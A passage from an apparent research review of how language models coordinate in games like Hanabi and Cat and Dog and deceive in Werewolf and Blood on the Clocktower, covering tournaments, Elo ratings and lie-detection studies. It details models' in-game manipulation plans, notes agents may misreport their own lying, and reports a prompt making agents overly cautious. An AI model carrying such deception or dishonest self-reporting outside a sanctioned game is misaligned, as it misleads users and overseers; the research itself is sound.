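Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. If a model interprets the light consistently, this is a good reason to use it, since the copy should interpret it the same way. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell accordingly, from about 75% to about 5%. But it now turned the light on for both animals, confident in a shared convention that did not exist, so its copy could only guess. This is perhaps the clearest failure in the study, because GPT-5.2 could have predicted its partner's interpretation by imagining itself in Bob's position.

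Changes in wording that didn't change the payoffs also affected play. When the choice was between a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small models less often. Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point, especially when the instructions were in German, even though removing the wall guarantees 5. This suggests that some of its earlier success came from caution. Caution probably doesn't explain all of that success, though, since both small models played markedly worse when the researchers turned their reasoning off.

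Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do badly in Cat and Dog for at least two reasons. It may reason poorly about its partner's beliefs, or it may fail to notice that the players have no agreed code.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Hayler and colleagues tested whether stronger models, or models that reason for longer, would detect the trap. They used three newer models as Alice and varied how much each one reasoned. The table shows how often the models removed the wall.

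| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning greatly helped Claude Opus 5 but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did much worse than the older GPT-5.2. Among Google's models, the newer one did better. Gemini 3 Pro relied on its light code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall.

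Extra reasoning may even hurt smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, apparently because it more often assumed its partner would share a convention. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores changed by little more than their margin of error.

Cat and Dog was one of nine small games in a wider test of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In other games, two players had to pass each other in a narrow tunnel or cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Hayler and colleagues expected almost no failures in games this simple, and they conclude that both models failed too often in seven of the nine. In those seven, GPT-5.2 failed 9% to 22% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 4% to 53%, though a 4% failure rate is low. The games paired copies of the same model, so they show that a model can misjudge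 even a copy of itself, but they give only indirect evidence about play with unfamiliar partners.

### A misread clue in small Hanabi

To see whether the same mistakes appear in a richer game, Hayler and colleagues had different models play three-colour Hanabi together. The team has three clue tokens, and one wrong card ends the game with a score of zero.

In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier clue had marked as a 1. It had also just drawn the red 1, which was playable. Gemini 3 Pro gave the clue "one", which pointed to both cards. Gemini reasoned that GPT-5.2 already knew the older card was a 1, so it would see that the clue was about the new card.

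GPT-5.2 followed what human players call the Good Touch Principle, under which players point out only cards that will eventually be useful. It concluded that both of its 1s must be playable and played the older one, which lost the team its only life.

Both players followed the rules and kept track of the stacks, unlike the model that played a 5 on a 2 in the full game. They made different assumptions about what the other meant, and either assumption would have worked if both had shared it. Gemini erred by considering the information GPT-5.2 had but not how it would choose between two marked cards. The clue "red" would have pointed to the red 1 alone. Hayler and colleagues found that most failures in this version came from such mismatched assumptions.

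### Where models read each other well

The same study reports a more encouraging result from a game called Hint-Guess. One player, the hinter, knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of her own cards as a hint. Suppose the guesser holds a red circle and a blue square, and the hinter holds a red triangle and a green star. If the target is the blue square, neither of the hinter's cards resembles it. She shows the green star, because she would have shown the red triangle for the red circle. The guesser has to work out why she did not show the triangle, much as a Hanabi player learns from a clue that a partner did not give.

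Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast played this game in mixed pairs. In every game of this kind, all four chose the hint a person would choose, and their partners understood it. In a harder type, where one of the hinter's cards partly resembles the target, the average success rate was 92%, and most of the errors came when Grok gave the hint. Each figure comes from only 12 games per hinter.

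Unlike Cat and Dog, where a light bulb has no resemblance to a cat, the cards give players something to reason from, such as a match in colour. The models seem able to draw an inference that both sides can reconstruct, but poor at recognising when no such inference is available.

### Giving every agent the same principles

Hayler and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a short text that separate developers could agree to put in their agents' prompts. The text, which does not mention Cat and Dog, instructs the agent to avoid any signal that "could be replaced by a different, equivalent convention" and any division of roles that would work equally well if the players swapped.

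With this text, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game of Cat and Dog, in all 16 pairings. Showing the models examples of good teamwork from three other games was much less reliable. In the wider test, the text reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with different labels, players can try a code, see whether it works and keep using it. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. On the collapsing bridge, copies of Grok got stuck more often with the text, each waiting for the other to go first. The text did not improve scores in small Hanabi.

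An automated search produced a shorter rule by having a language model repeatedly revise the text and keeping the versions that improved cross-play. The rule is to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the shorter rule did better than the original text.

These results are useful for building agents, but they are weak evidence of theory of mind. The written rule gives the agent the insight that Cat and Dog is meant to test, and the agent can follow the rule without forming any view of its partner.

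### Writing the player in advance

A language model can also write a program that plays the game for it. When Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write such programs for Cat and Dog in a single step, the programs averaged 9.8 points in self-play and −0.5 when paired with programs by other models. Even programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in separate runs averaged −7.5 when paired with each other, though over only three pairings.

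Many of the programs relied on alphabetical or numerical order. Some matched "cat" with "on" because both come first in their pairs. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also fails across languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Chirra and colleagues returned to this approach with newer models and a longer procedure. They gave each model a description of the game, a coding tool such as Codex or Claude Code, and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with partners from other, independent runs. The model could test drafts only in self-play, so it had to judge whether a good score would carry over to unfamiliar partners. It recorded the idea behind each revision and the result, then chose a final version, which played every game without further input from the model.

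Each model did this six times, each time in a fresh session with a differently worded prompt. Some Hanabi runs also included a written guide to Level 1 of the H-group conventions, a published system that many human players use. These runs test whether a model can use written conventions to cooperate reliably. They go beyond zero-shot coordination because the partners have agreed on the conventions in advance.

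### Hanabi scores with unfamiliar partners

The outside partners were Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-group conventions, and two bots from the AH2AC2 benchmark that were trained on more than 147,000 games between people. When playing with copies of themselves, Will-Hanabi averages 21.1 points and the AH2AC2 bots average 23.8. The table gives average scores for two-player games, in which a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

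| Player | Written conventions | Self-play | Other runs | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play training | No | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning | No | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
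| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid (Astra) | Yes | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid (Fable) | Yes | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Off-belief learning is a reinforcement-learning method that discourages private codes by having the program interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. It outscores every language model's program in self-play and in cross-play between runs, but the language models' programs' scores drop far less when the partner changes. Without any written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs score about the same as off-belief learning with the AH2AC2 bots and nearly three times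 as high with Will-Hanabi.

Written conventions raise the scores of all four models in the table by about 5 to 11 points when they play with Will-Hanabi, which follows the same conventions. Fable's score of 20.25 is close to what Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. The conventions make little difference with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned their habits from a broad range of human games. Using the conventions with these bots, Fable and Claude Opus 5 score about a point lower and the two GPT models about a point higher, but most of these changes are no larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

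Weaker models could not make good use of the guide. With it, GPT-5.5's self-play score fell from 16.8 to 11.4, and the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, fell from 13.8 to 1.5. The detailed advice in the Sherlock prompt had a similar effect on the weaker models in Ramesh and colleagues' study.

For the hybrids, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play and penalized it whenever its choices departed from those of a language model's program. The network kept the program's conventions and learned to play more precisely over an enormous number of practice games. Both hybrids score about 24 in self-play, and they score higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than it does with a copy of itself. That makes them the best partners in the table, although the language model contributes only the program used in their training.

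### What the programs assume about their partners

Because these players are programs, anyone can read in their code how they treat a partner. One of Fable's Hanabi programs, written without the guide, predicts which card its partner will discard before and after each possible clue. It then favours clues that keep the partner from discarding a valuable card. If it plays a card that a clue seemed to recommend and the team loses a life, it gives such clues less weight. After a second failure, it relies only on their literal content.

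With the guide, the programs also learned the finesse, in which a player acts on a teammate's plan that relies on someone else's mistaken belief. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs started this move in 43% of the positions that allowed it and completed it in 32%. Will-Hanabi started it in 57% and completed it in 48%. Without the guide, Astra's programs started it in fewer than 1% and never completed it. These programs needed the written conventions to use the finesse, whereas a human player might discover it by working out what a strange clue could mean.

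In some kitchens in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, only one player can see which dish to make and has to signal it to the other without an agreed code. One of Fable's programs starts with 17 possible explanations of what its partner's position and direction might mean, including that they mean nothing, and revises their probabilities after each delivery. One of Astra's programs records how its partner responded to each signal and tries another if the partner ignores it. When programs from Fable's independent runs were paired with each other, they averaged 172 and 218 points in the two kitchens designed for this problem, while no earlier method in the comparison scored above 23.

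In another Overcooked experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to maximise self-play scores instead. The more capable models scored higher in self-play but also had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Much therefore depends on the instructions, because models that are good at avoiding private codes are evidently also good at inventing them.

The programs also did well at Yokai, in which two players privately look at face-down cards and move them around, trying to gather each colour into one connected group. A player can see which cards the partner has looked at, but not what was on them. If the partner then puts two of those cards together, they are probably the same colour. In the nine-card version that tests memory, independent runs of Fable averaged 6.9 and those of Astra 6.5, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people.

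The human figure comes from only 25 games, and Chirra and colleagues call it illustrative. People also have to remember the cards they have seen, whereas a program can store them, so the comparison does not show that the programs are better at reading a partner.

### What the models already knew

Unfamiliar partners can cooperate more easily if they were trained on the same text. Two models that both learned the H-group conventions in training effectively share a code, even if the prompt doesn't include the conventions.

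Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking four models 12 questions about the Level 1 conventions and giving them 12 example positions to interpret. The models earned 83% to 89% of the points on the recall questions but only 42% to 75% on the example positions, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest. Models could often define a convention but still misread a clue that depended on it.

This makes the Hanabi results without written conventions harder to interpret. Some of the 14.87 points that Fable's programs score with Will-Hanabi may come from human conventions the model already knew, while off-belief learning starts without any such knowledge. This may also explain why the guide helped so much, since it included worked examples and the models could test their programs before choosing one.

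Prior knowledge explains less of the performance in Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six kitchens or say what makes each one difficult, yet its programs scored higher in cross-play than every earlier method. The programs also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. This is decent evidence against memorised solutions. The models may still share more general ideas about what a sensible partner does, but people rely on such ideas too.

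### How far the two studies conflict

Hayler and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to coordinate even in very simple games, while Chirra and colleagues conclude that coding agents are good at zero-shot coordination. Much of the difference comes from the models they tested. When Chirra and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a Hanabi program in a single step, as in Hayler and colleagues' study, programs from independent runs averaged 18.9 points when paired with each other. Testing and revision raised that average only to 19.4, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 7.0 to 13.2.

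Newer models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both studies. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the wall in Cat and Dog, yet its Hanabi programs cooperate fairly well. Without written conventions, though, those programs score 3.2 points lower with a program from another run than with a copy of themselves, the largest drop among the four models. Opus 5 usually removed the wall when it reasoned at length, and its programs' scores drop by only 0.7 points.

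The games also differ. A Hanabi clue has a literal meaning that every player understands, so a program can always fall back on it, whereas the light in Cat and Dog means nothing until the players agree on a code. The closest equivalent in Chirra and colleagues' study is a pair of Overcooked kitchens with a button that shows the cook the recipe but deducts 5 points. Like removing the wall, pressing the button provides the information directly, so the players don't need a code. Astra's programs learned to press it at useful moments, and its independent runs averaged 137 and 150 points, against 46 and 83 for the best earlier methods. So the newest models can apparently find this kind of solution, at least when they have time to write and test a program.

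The most important difference for judging theory of mind is when the reasoning takes place. A model that plays directly has to interpret its current partner's moves during the game, while a model that writes a program has up to two hours beforehand to consider how partners in general might behave. The program then applies the model's conclusions. Writing it takes foresight about other players, but once the game begins, the program can adapt to its partner only in the ways the model planned for.

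The two sets of results are compatible, because neither study tests GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 in Cat and Dog or has them play Hanabi move by move with a stranger. Slightly older models played unreliably when they chose moves directly and the signals were arbitrary, while programs written by the newest models work well where signals have some meaning of their own.

### Mixed teams in full Hanabi

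The evidence on language models playing full Hanabi directly with a different model is older and more limited. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini on teams otherwise made up of o4-mini, with each agent keeping its own notes. The mixed teams scored higher than an all-o4-mini team (11.3 points) but lower than an all-Grok-3-mini team (14.9). Even in teams of five, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, it added about 1.7 points.

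If the two models had been using incompatible private codes, the mixed teams should have done worse than either model's own team, as often happens with reinforcement-learning programs. They did not, which is mildly encouraging. But the models may have had few conventions that could conflict, and Grok-3-mini kept better records than o4-mini, so it could have helped by making fewer mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this pairing and call the evidence preliminary.

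## Ranking agents in Werewolf and similar games

A Hanabi team gets a score out of 25, but a game of Werewolf only has a winner. Wolves may win because they lied well or because the villagers were easy to fool. Researchers therefore have models play each other many times and rank them by the results.

### How to set up a tournament

In the simplest design, copies of one model play all the wolves and copies of another play the whole village. One model wins each game, so the results are easy to turn into a ranking. But as in Hanabi self-play, the copies share habits, so two wolves may coordinate unusually well and the villagers may all fall for the same lie.

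At a mixed table, different models play on the same side. This is closer to a game among people, and it tests whether a model can work with unfamiliar teammates. But a model at an eight-player table has only one vote, so it takes far more games to separate the effect of its play from that of the other players.

When different models play together, they may also favour copies of themselves. In *Carrot Parsnip*, a social deduction game for testing language models, a deceptive "Parsnip" hides among honest "Carrots". Grok tended to vote out Claude Haiku rather than another Grok, even when every player was a Carrot. It voted Haiku out far more often when Haiku was the Parsnip, so it does seem able to detect deception, but counting only its correct votes would have exaggerated that ability.

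Each model should also play both sides equally often, because the sides are rarely equally strong. Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for a more complicated relative of Werewolf, does this by having two models play each match twice. According to its *How It Works*, the roles stay the same in the second game and the models switch teams.

An overall rating can hide large differences in how well a model plays each side, so some tournaments also report results by side. On Clocktower Radio, DeepSeek V3.2 won 37% of its games on the deceiving side but 13% on the honest side. Most models there do better on the honest side.

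Speaking order matters too, because the last speaker before a vote can accuse someone who has no chance to reply. Clocktower Radio shuffles the order at the start of each phase. The French startup Foaster has its agents choose whether to defend themselves, attack or analyse, and lets the defenders speak first.

### From wins to Elo ratings

Many tournaments convert their results into Elo ratings, which chess players have long used. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that it will win this share of their games:

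1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of the time. If the gap is 430 points, the higher-rated model should win about 92% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 1/1.084 ≈ 0.92.

The predicted results of games depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. A model rated 1,500 in one tournament may therefore be much stronger than a model rated 1,500 in another.

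After each game, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one game can move a rating. If K is 32, a favourite with a 92% chance of winning gains about 2.5 points for a win and loses about 29.5 for a loss.

This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over a career. A language model stays the same between releases and can play many games at once, so the order of its games doesn't matter. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) makes this point and adds that the right settings for rating AI models aren't always obvious.

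One alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve but fits all the ratings to all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. Clocktower Radio switched to this method in April 2026 to make its ratings more stable, according to its *Changelog*.

Neither method removes the effect of chance. If two equally good models play 60 games, the margin of error on the win rate is about 13 percentage points either way, or roughly 90 Elo points. Halving that margin takes four times as many games.

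Clocktower Radio's rankings illustrate the problem. In an earlier version of its table, Kimi K2.6 was first after 34 matches, winning 74% of its games on the deceiving side. After more matches, that figure had fallen to 62% and MiMo-V2.5-Pro was first. The two models' margins of error overlap in both versions, so either may be the better player.

The formula also roughly estimates one side's advantage in rating points. The honest side won 60% of Clocktower Radio's 1,560 games, which would be an advantage of about 70 points between equally skilled models. By the same calculation, Game Arena's rule changes reduced the village's advantage from about 176 points to 47.

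Switching sides keeps one side's advantage from favouring either model, but a lopsided game still makes it hard to tell the models apart. If the village nearly always won, most two-game matches would end in one win each, however different the models were.

### Werewolf tournaments from 2024 to 2026

Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen at Google Research published an early tournament, Werewolf Arena, in 2024. Its agents bid for the next turn to speak. Foaster built on this work in 2025 with a round robin of seven models, in which every pair played ten games.

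Foaster's games have two wolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch. The players elect a mayor before the first night, and the mayor breaks tied votes. Foaster added the election because players otherwise have little to discuss on the first day. With only four villagers, one or two wrong votes can decide the game.

The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, with 1,492 Elo points and 58 wins in 60 games (96.7%). If each pair of models split its games evenly between the wolves and the village, GPT-5 won at least 28 of its 30 games on each side. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with 1,261 points, and the open model GPT-oss-120B was last with 980.

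These ratings understate GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 won six more games than the roughly 52 that the Elo formula predicts from the gaps between its rating and those of its six opponents. A likely reason is that Elo ratings change only a little after each game, and 60 games were too few for GPT-5's rating to fully reflect its results. Three of the middle models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-mini, are within 15 points of each other, which is too close to rank them after so few games.

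Foaster also measured how often the wolves successfully manipulated the village. GPT-5's success rate was 93% on both the first and second days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. Foaster attributes the declines to information building up during a game, which makes deception harder. By the second day, villagers can check a lie against earlier statements and votes.

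In one game, Kimi-K2 failed to track what other players knew, then made a clever attempt to recover. After a first night with no deaths, a Kimi-K2 wolf called Hugo asked the village why the wolves had chosen Alice. Alice pointed out that only the wolves and the witch could know whom the wolves had attacked. Hugo replied that he was the witch and had saved her.

In his private reasoning, Hugo predicted that the real witch might stay silent to avoid exposing herself. This is a second-order belief if he meant that she would fear what the wolves might do once they knew who she was. He also planned a reply in case she spoke up, but he overlooked that she could kill him at night without speaking. She knew for certain that he was lying, and she used her death potion in response to the deception.

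Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on a leaderboard dated 22 January, which ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. Kelly credits the two models with noticing when a player's votes contradict what the player said publicly, and using this to win over their teammates.

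The organisers had tested the rules in games where every player was Gemini 3 Pro. With a different model, they might have balanced the sides differently, though this does not mean that the rules favour Gemini. All the models on that leaderboard are older than those leading the newest test, which uses a different game.

### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a social deduction game with the same basic structure as Werewolf. Most players are good and try to find and execute the Demon, who leads a small evil team and kills a player each night. The evil players know who their teammates are.

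Clocktower differs from Werewolf mainly in that every player has a special role and some of the information players receive is false. The Fortune Teller, for example, picks two players each night and is told whether one of them is the Demon, but one other player falsely registers as the Demon for the whole game. Players therefore have to consider that a speaker may be honest but wrong, while a villager in Werewolf mostly has to decide whether a speaker is lying.

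The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reported the results of 386 games, which he published in November. Copies of one model made up the good team, and copies of another made up the evil team. Building the benchmark and running the games cost him about $20,000.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did best on Clocktower Radio. Its rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A gap of that size corresponds to winning 92% of the time. The gap is several times larger than the usual margins of error, so Astra is very probably the better player, even if the exact difference is uncertain.

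*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the test, reports that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, was 580 points below Astra, so the formula predicts that Astra would beat it 97% of the time. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes mostly from the good side, where OpenAI's models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence, while the two companies' models are nearly equal on the evil side.

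Patel concludes that models have become much better at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning within a few months, but are still limited in planning over a long game.

In Blanco's figures, GPT-5.4 is about 150 points below Claude Opus 4.6. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 is 64 points above Claude Opus 4.6, despite playing at a low reasoning setting. This reversal could be due to chance, given Clocktower Radio's wide margins of error, or to the different prompts and opponents in the two tests.

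### Why wins are hard to interpret

A village wins when someone finds the right suspect and enough of the others agree. The result is the same whether it loses because nobody worked out who the wolves were or because the one player who did could not persuade the rest. Patel's three explanations for Astra's rise are all plausible, but the rating cannot distinguish between them. If Astra's advantage is mainly when it plays as a villager, resisting lies probably matters more than telling them well.

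Even a successful lie may involve little theory of mind. In one of Foaster's games, the seer, played by GPT-oss-120B, correctly accused a wolf played by Grok 4. The wolf replied that it was the real seer and its accuser was a wolf. The only other villager believed this and voted with the wolves to exile the seer. The wolf was about to be exiled anyway, so it risked nothing by lying and could have done so without any idea of what that villager thought.

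Grok 4's results also depended heavily on the opponent. Its two wolves habitually defended each other immediately and in similar terms. In the game against GPT-oss-120B, the second wolf's quick support helped the lie succeed. Against a village of Qwen3 models, the same habit exposed both wolves, because the villagers noticed that they always defended each other "in sync". A model with this habit will get a higher rating in a tournament with gullible villages than in one with careful villages.

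The scaffold affects the ratings as well. Clocktower Radio has its agents compress the game's history into short notes, because the game's designers balanced it for people with imperfect memories. An agent may therefore lose because it kept poor notes, as o4-mini did in Hanabi. The prompt also requires agents to consider several explanations of the evidence before they act. This significantly improved play for all models, including those that already reason at length on their own.

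Finally, the game program may contain bugs that readers can't detect from a table of ratings. On 28 April 2026, Clocktower Radio fixed one that had made some games end incorrectly when a player was poisoned.

To see whether an agent reasoned about other players, one has to read the games. Patel describes two in detail, but he chose them because they impressed him, so they are evidence of what the models can do, not of how often they do it. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has 538 games with every player's reasoning, which would be enough to count how often plans like those in Patel's games occur.

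### The teammate who volunteered to die

In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, an evil role whose power keeps working after the player dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, calling himself "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper".

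The Undertaker is a player on the good team who learns the true role of someone the village has executed. The village executed Alex after Harper's accusation. The Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information must have been real. Harper became the most trusted player and stayed alive until the evil team won.

Alex's plan depends on several beliefs. He knows that he is evil and that Harper is the Demon. He expects the Undertaker to learn, and believe, that he was the Baron, which is a first-order belief about the Undertaker. He also expects the Undertaker to think that Harper learned this through the Investigator's power, when Harper knew it from the start as a member of the evil team. This is a second-order belief, because Alex is predicting what the Undertaker will think about how Harper knew.

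The plan involves another level of reasoning if Alex considered why the good players would not suspect a trick. They would have to assume that a Demon wants to keep its teammates alive. Alex does not mention this assumption in his message, so he may have taken it for granted.

The village made an error that mirrors Alex's reasoning. The villagers were right that Harper had known Alex was evil, but they did not consider that a Demon could also have known. Either an honest Investigator or a Demon willing to give up a teammate might have accused Alex, so the Undertaker's discovery was by itself weak evidence that Harper was good. According to Blanco, OpenAI's models treat this kind of isolated evidence with more suspicion.

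Sacrificing a teammate is a familiar tactic in these games, and models' training data may have included it. Foaster found that a later version of Kimi-K2 regularly turned against its fellow wolf when the village was about to exile that wolf. An agent could do this by following a simple rule, such as "join the majority against a partner who is already lost". Alex's plan is better evidence of theory of mind because nobody had yet accused him, and because he named in advance the player whose discovery would make Harper look honest.

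### The heir's deal

In Patel's other example, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and the older Claude Opus 4.6 played the good team. One of the good players was the Saint. If the village executes the Saint, the evil team wins at once, so good players are normally very reluctant to vote for anyone who claims to be the Saint.

The Saint had helped the town corner the real Demon, and the execution was close. The good team normally wins when the Demon dies, but one evil player had a secret power that would then make her the new Demon. She noted privately that the town "wouldn't have any way to know".

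This heir joined the calls to execute the Demon rather than defending him, and proposed a deal. If the game continued after the execution, the village should execute the Saint the next day. The Saint called this a "fair deal" because he was sure they had found the Demon. The Demon used his last words to support the plan, telling the others to remember, when the game went on, who had lied to them.

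| What the heir knew or predicted | Kind of belief |
|---|---|
| The accused player is the Demon, and his death will make her the new Demon. | Knowledge of the game |
| The Saint expects the game to end, so he will accept the deal. | First-order |
| When the game continues, the villagers will think that the dead player was not the Demon. | First-order |
| They will then think that the Saint was trying to get a good player executed. | Second-order |

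The last prediction matters most. The villagers have to form a false belief about the Demon and infer from it something false about the Saint's intentions. The heir also has to see that the Saint cannot protect himself by reasoning correctly from what he knows. The Saint is right about the Demon, so he agrees to the terms that could get him executed.

However, she told the villagers in advance what it would mean if the game continued, rather than leaving them to work it out, and she got the Saint to accept this in public. This is good persuasion, and it makes the plan depend less on accurately predicting how each villager would reason.

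The plan also has a weak point, because the heir had called for the same execution as the Saint. If pushing for an innocent player's death is suspicious, the villagers should suspect her too. They could also consider that somebody had inherited the Demon's role. In 1,560 games, Clocktower Radio counted 137 cases where the Scarlet Woman, an evil role with this power, became the Demon. An experienced player would consider this possibility before agreeing to the deal.

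## Measuring how agents lie and whom they believe

Some researchers score agents one statement at a time, because neither a win for the wolves nor a tournament rating shows which lies worked or who believed them. For each statement, they need to know whether the speaker meant to deceive and how the listeners' beliefs changed. The game program records neither, so they have to ask the agents or have someone else judge the transcript.

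### How WOLF scores a statement

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. They had the agents themselves score everything players said in debates and the reasons players gave for their votes.

After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, how sure it is of that label, and why. It also picks one of four kinds of deception. An omission leaves out something relevant, a distortion reframes something true, a misdirection draws attention elsewhere, and a fabrication is false. Dora, the wolf in the earlier example, is fabricating when she claims to have checked Emil and found a wolf. If she only remarks, truthfully, that Emil has been quiet today, that is a misdirection.

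The listeners fill in the same form about the speaker and add a suspicion score s, from 0 for full trust to 1 for certainty that the statement is deceptive. The program then updates each listener's running suspicion of that speaker:

new suspicion = 0.7 × s + 0.3 × old suspicion

Suppose a villager's suspicion of Dora is 0.4. If he rates her accusation 0.9, his suspicion rises to 0.75. If he then rates her next remark 0.2, it falls to about 0.37, below where it started. The two latest statements account for 91% of the score, although the formula is supposed to keep listeners from overreacting to one remark. A wolf can therefore almost cancel the effect of a suspicious remark by following it with a bland one, unless the listener's earlier doubts affect how he rates the new remark.

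### What the speakers admitted and the listeners noticed

The wolves won 70 of the 100 games and the village won 10. The other 20 ended without a winner.

| Role | Statements | Speaker labelled it deceptive | Listeners flagged it as deceptive | Average suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 50% | 48% |
| Wolf | 74 | 76% | 60% | 53% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 62% | 55% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% | 61% |

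Listeners suspected the wolves more than the ordinary villagers, but they suspected the seer and the doctor even more. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because both roles hold back information, which looks evasive. Suspicion of the seer averaged 57% before the seer revealed what it knew and 49% afterwards. Listeners improved as a game went on. Their suspicion of the wolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while their suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%.

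Agarwal and colleagues measured detection by comparing the listeners' flags with the speakers' own labels. Of the statements listeners flagged, speakers had labelled 77% deceptive, going by the published counts (the paper's summary gives 72%). But speakers had labelled 72% of all the judged statements deceptive, so a listener who flagged everything would have been right 72% of the time. The actual listeners were right in only 57% of their judgments. They could tell deceptive statements from honest ones only slightly, flagging 57% of those labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest.

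The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of wolves' turns, but the table by role covers 324 statements, and wolves labelled 76% of their own statements deceptive. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, ten games would produce 324 statements.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications, though there were only 28 fabrications. They also flagged honest statements more often than fabrications. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications get caught.

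### The trouble with self-labelled lies

The labels are the weakest part of WOLF's design. Villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, although an ordinary villager has no secret role to protect and usually gains by sharing what it knows. The wolves' figure is only about four points higher, which could easily be chance, so the labels probably reflect something other than lying, such as caution. Agarwal and colleagues report that villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out. They also acknowledge that asking agents to assess their own honesty may change the agents' behavior.

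A self-label also relies on the agent to report honestly whether it lied. If Dora lies but labels her statement honest, WOLF marks a villager wrong for detecting the lie.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had models play a text version of the video game of that name, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates on a spaceship and the survivors vote on whom to eject. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an outside judge, rated each step for lying and deception. By its ratings, crewmates almost never lied, a very different result for honest players from the one in WOLF. Differences in the game and the models may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

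Outside judges can also be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini's ten-point ratings were poorly calibrated, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used them only for yes-or-no labels. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026) instead tested whether a reader of the transcript could pick out the liars, in order to compare models' lies with people's.

Researchers can also change the game itself, as *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) does by adding a new role, the Jester.

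### Choosing to lie

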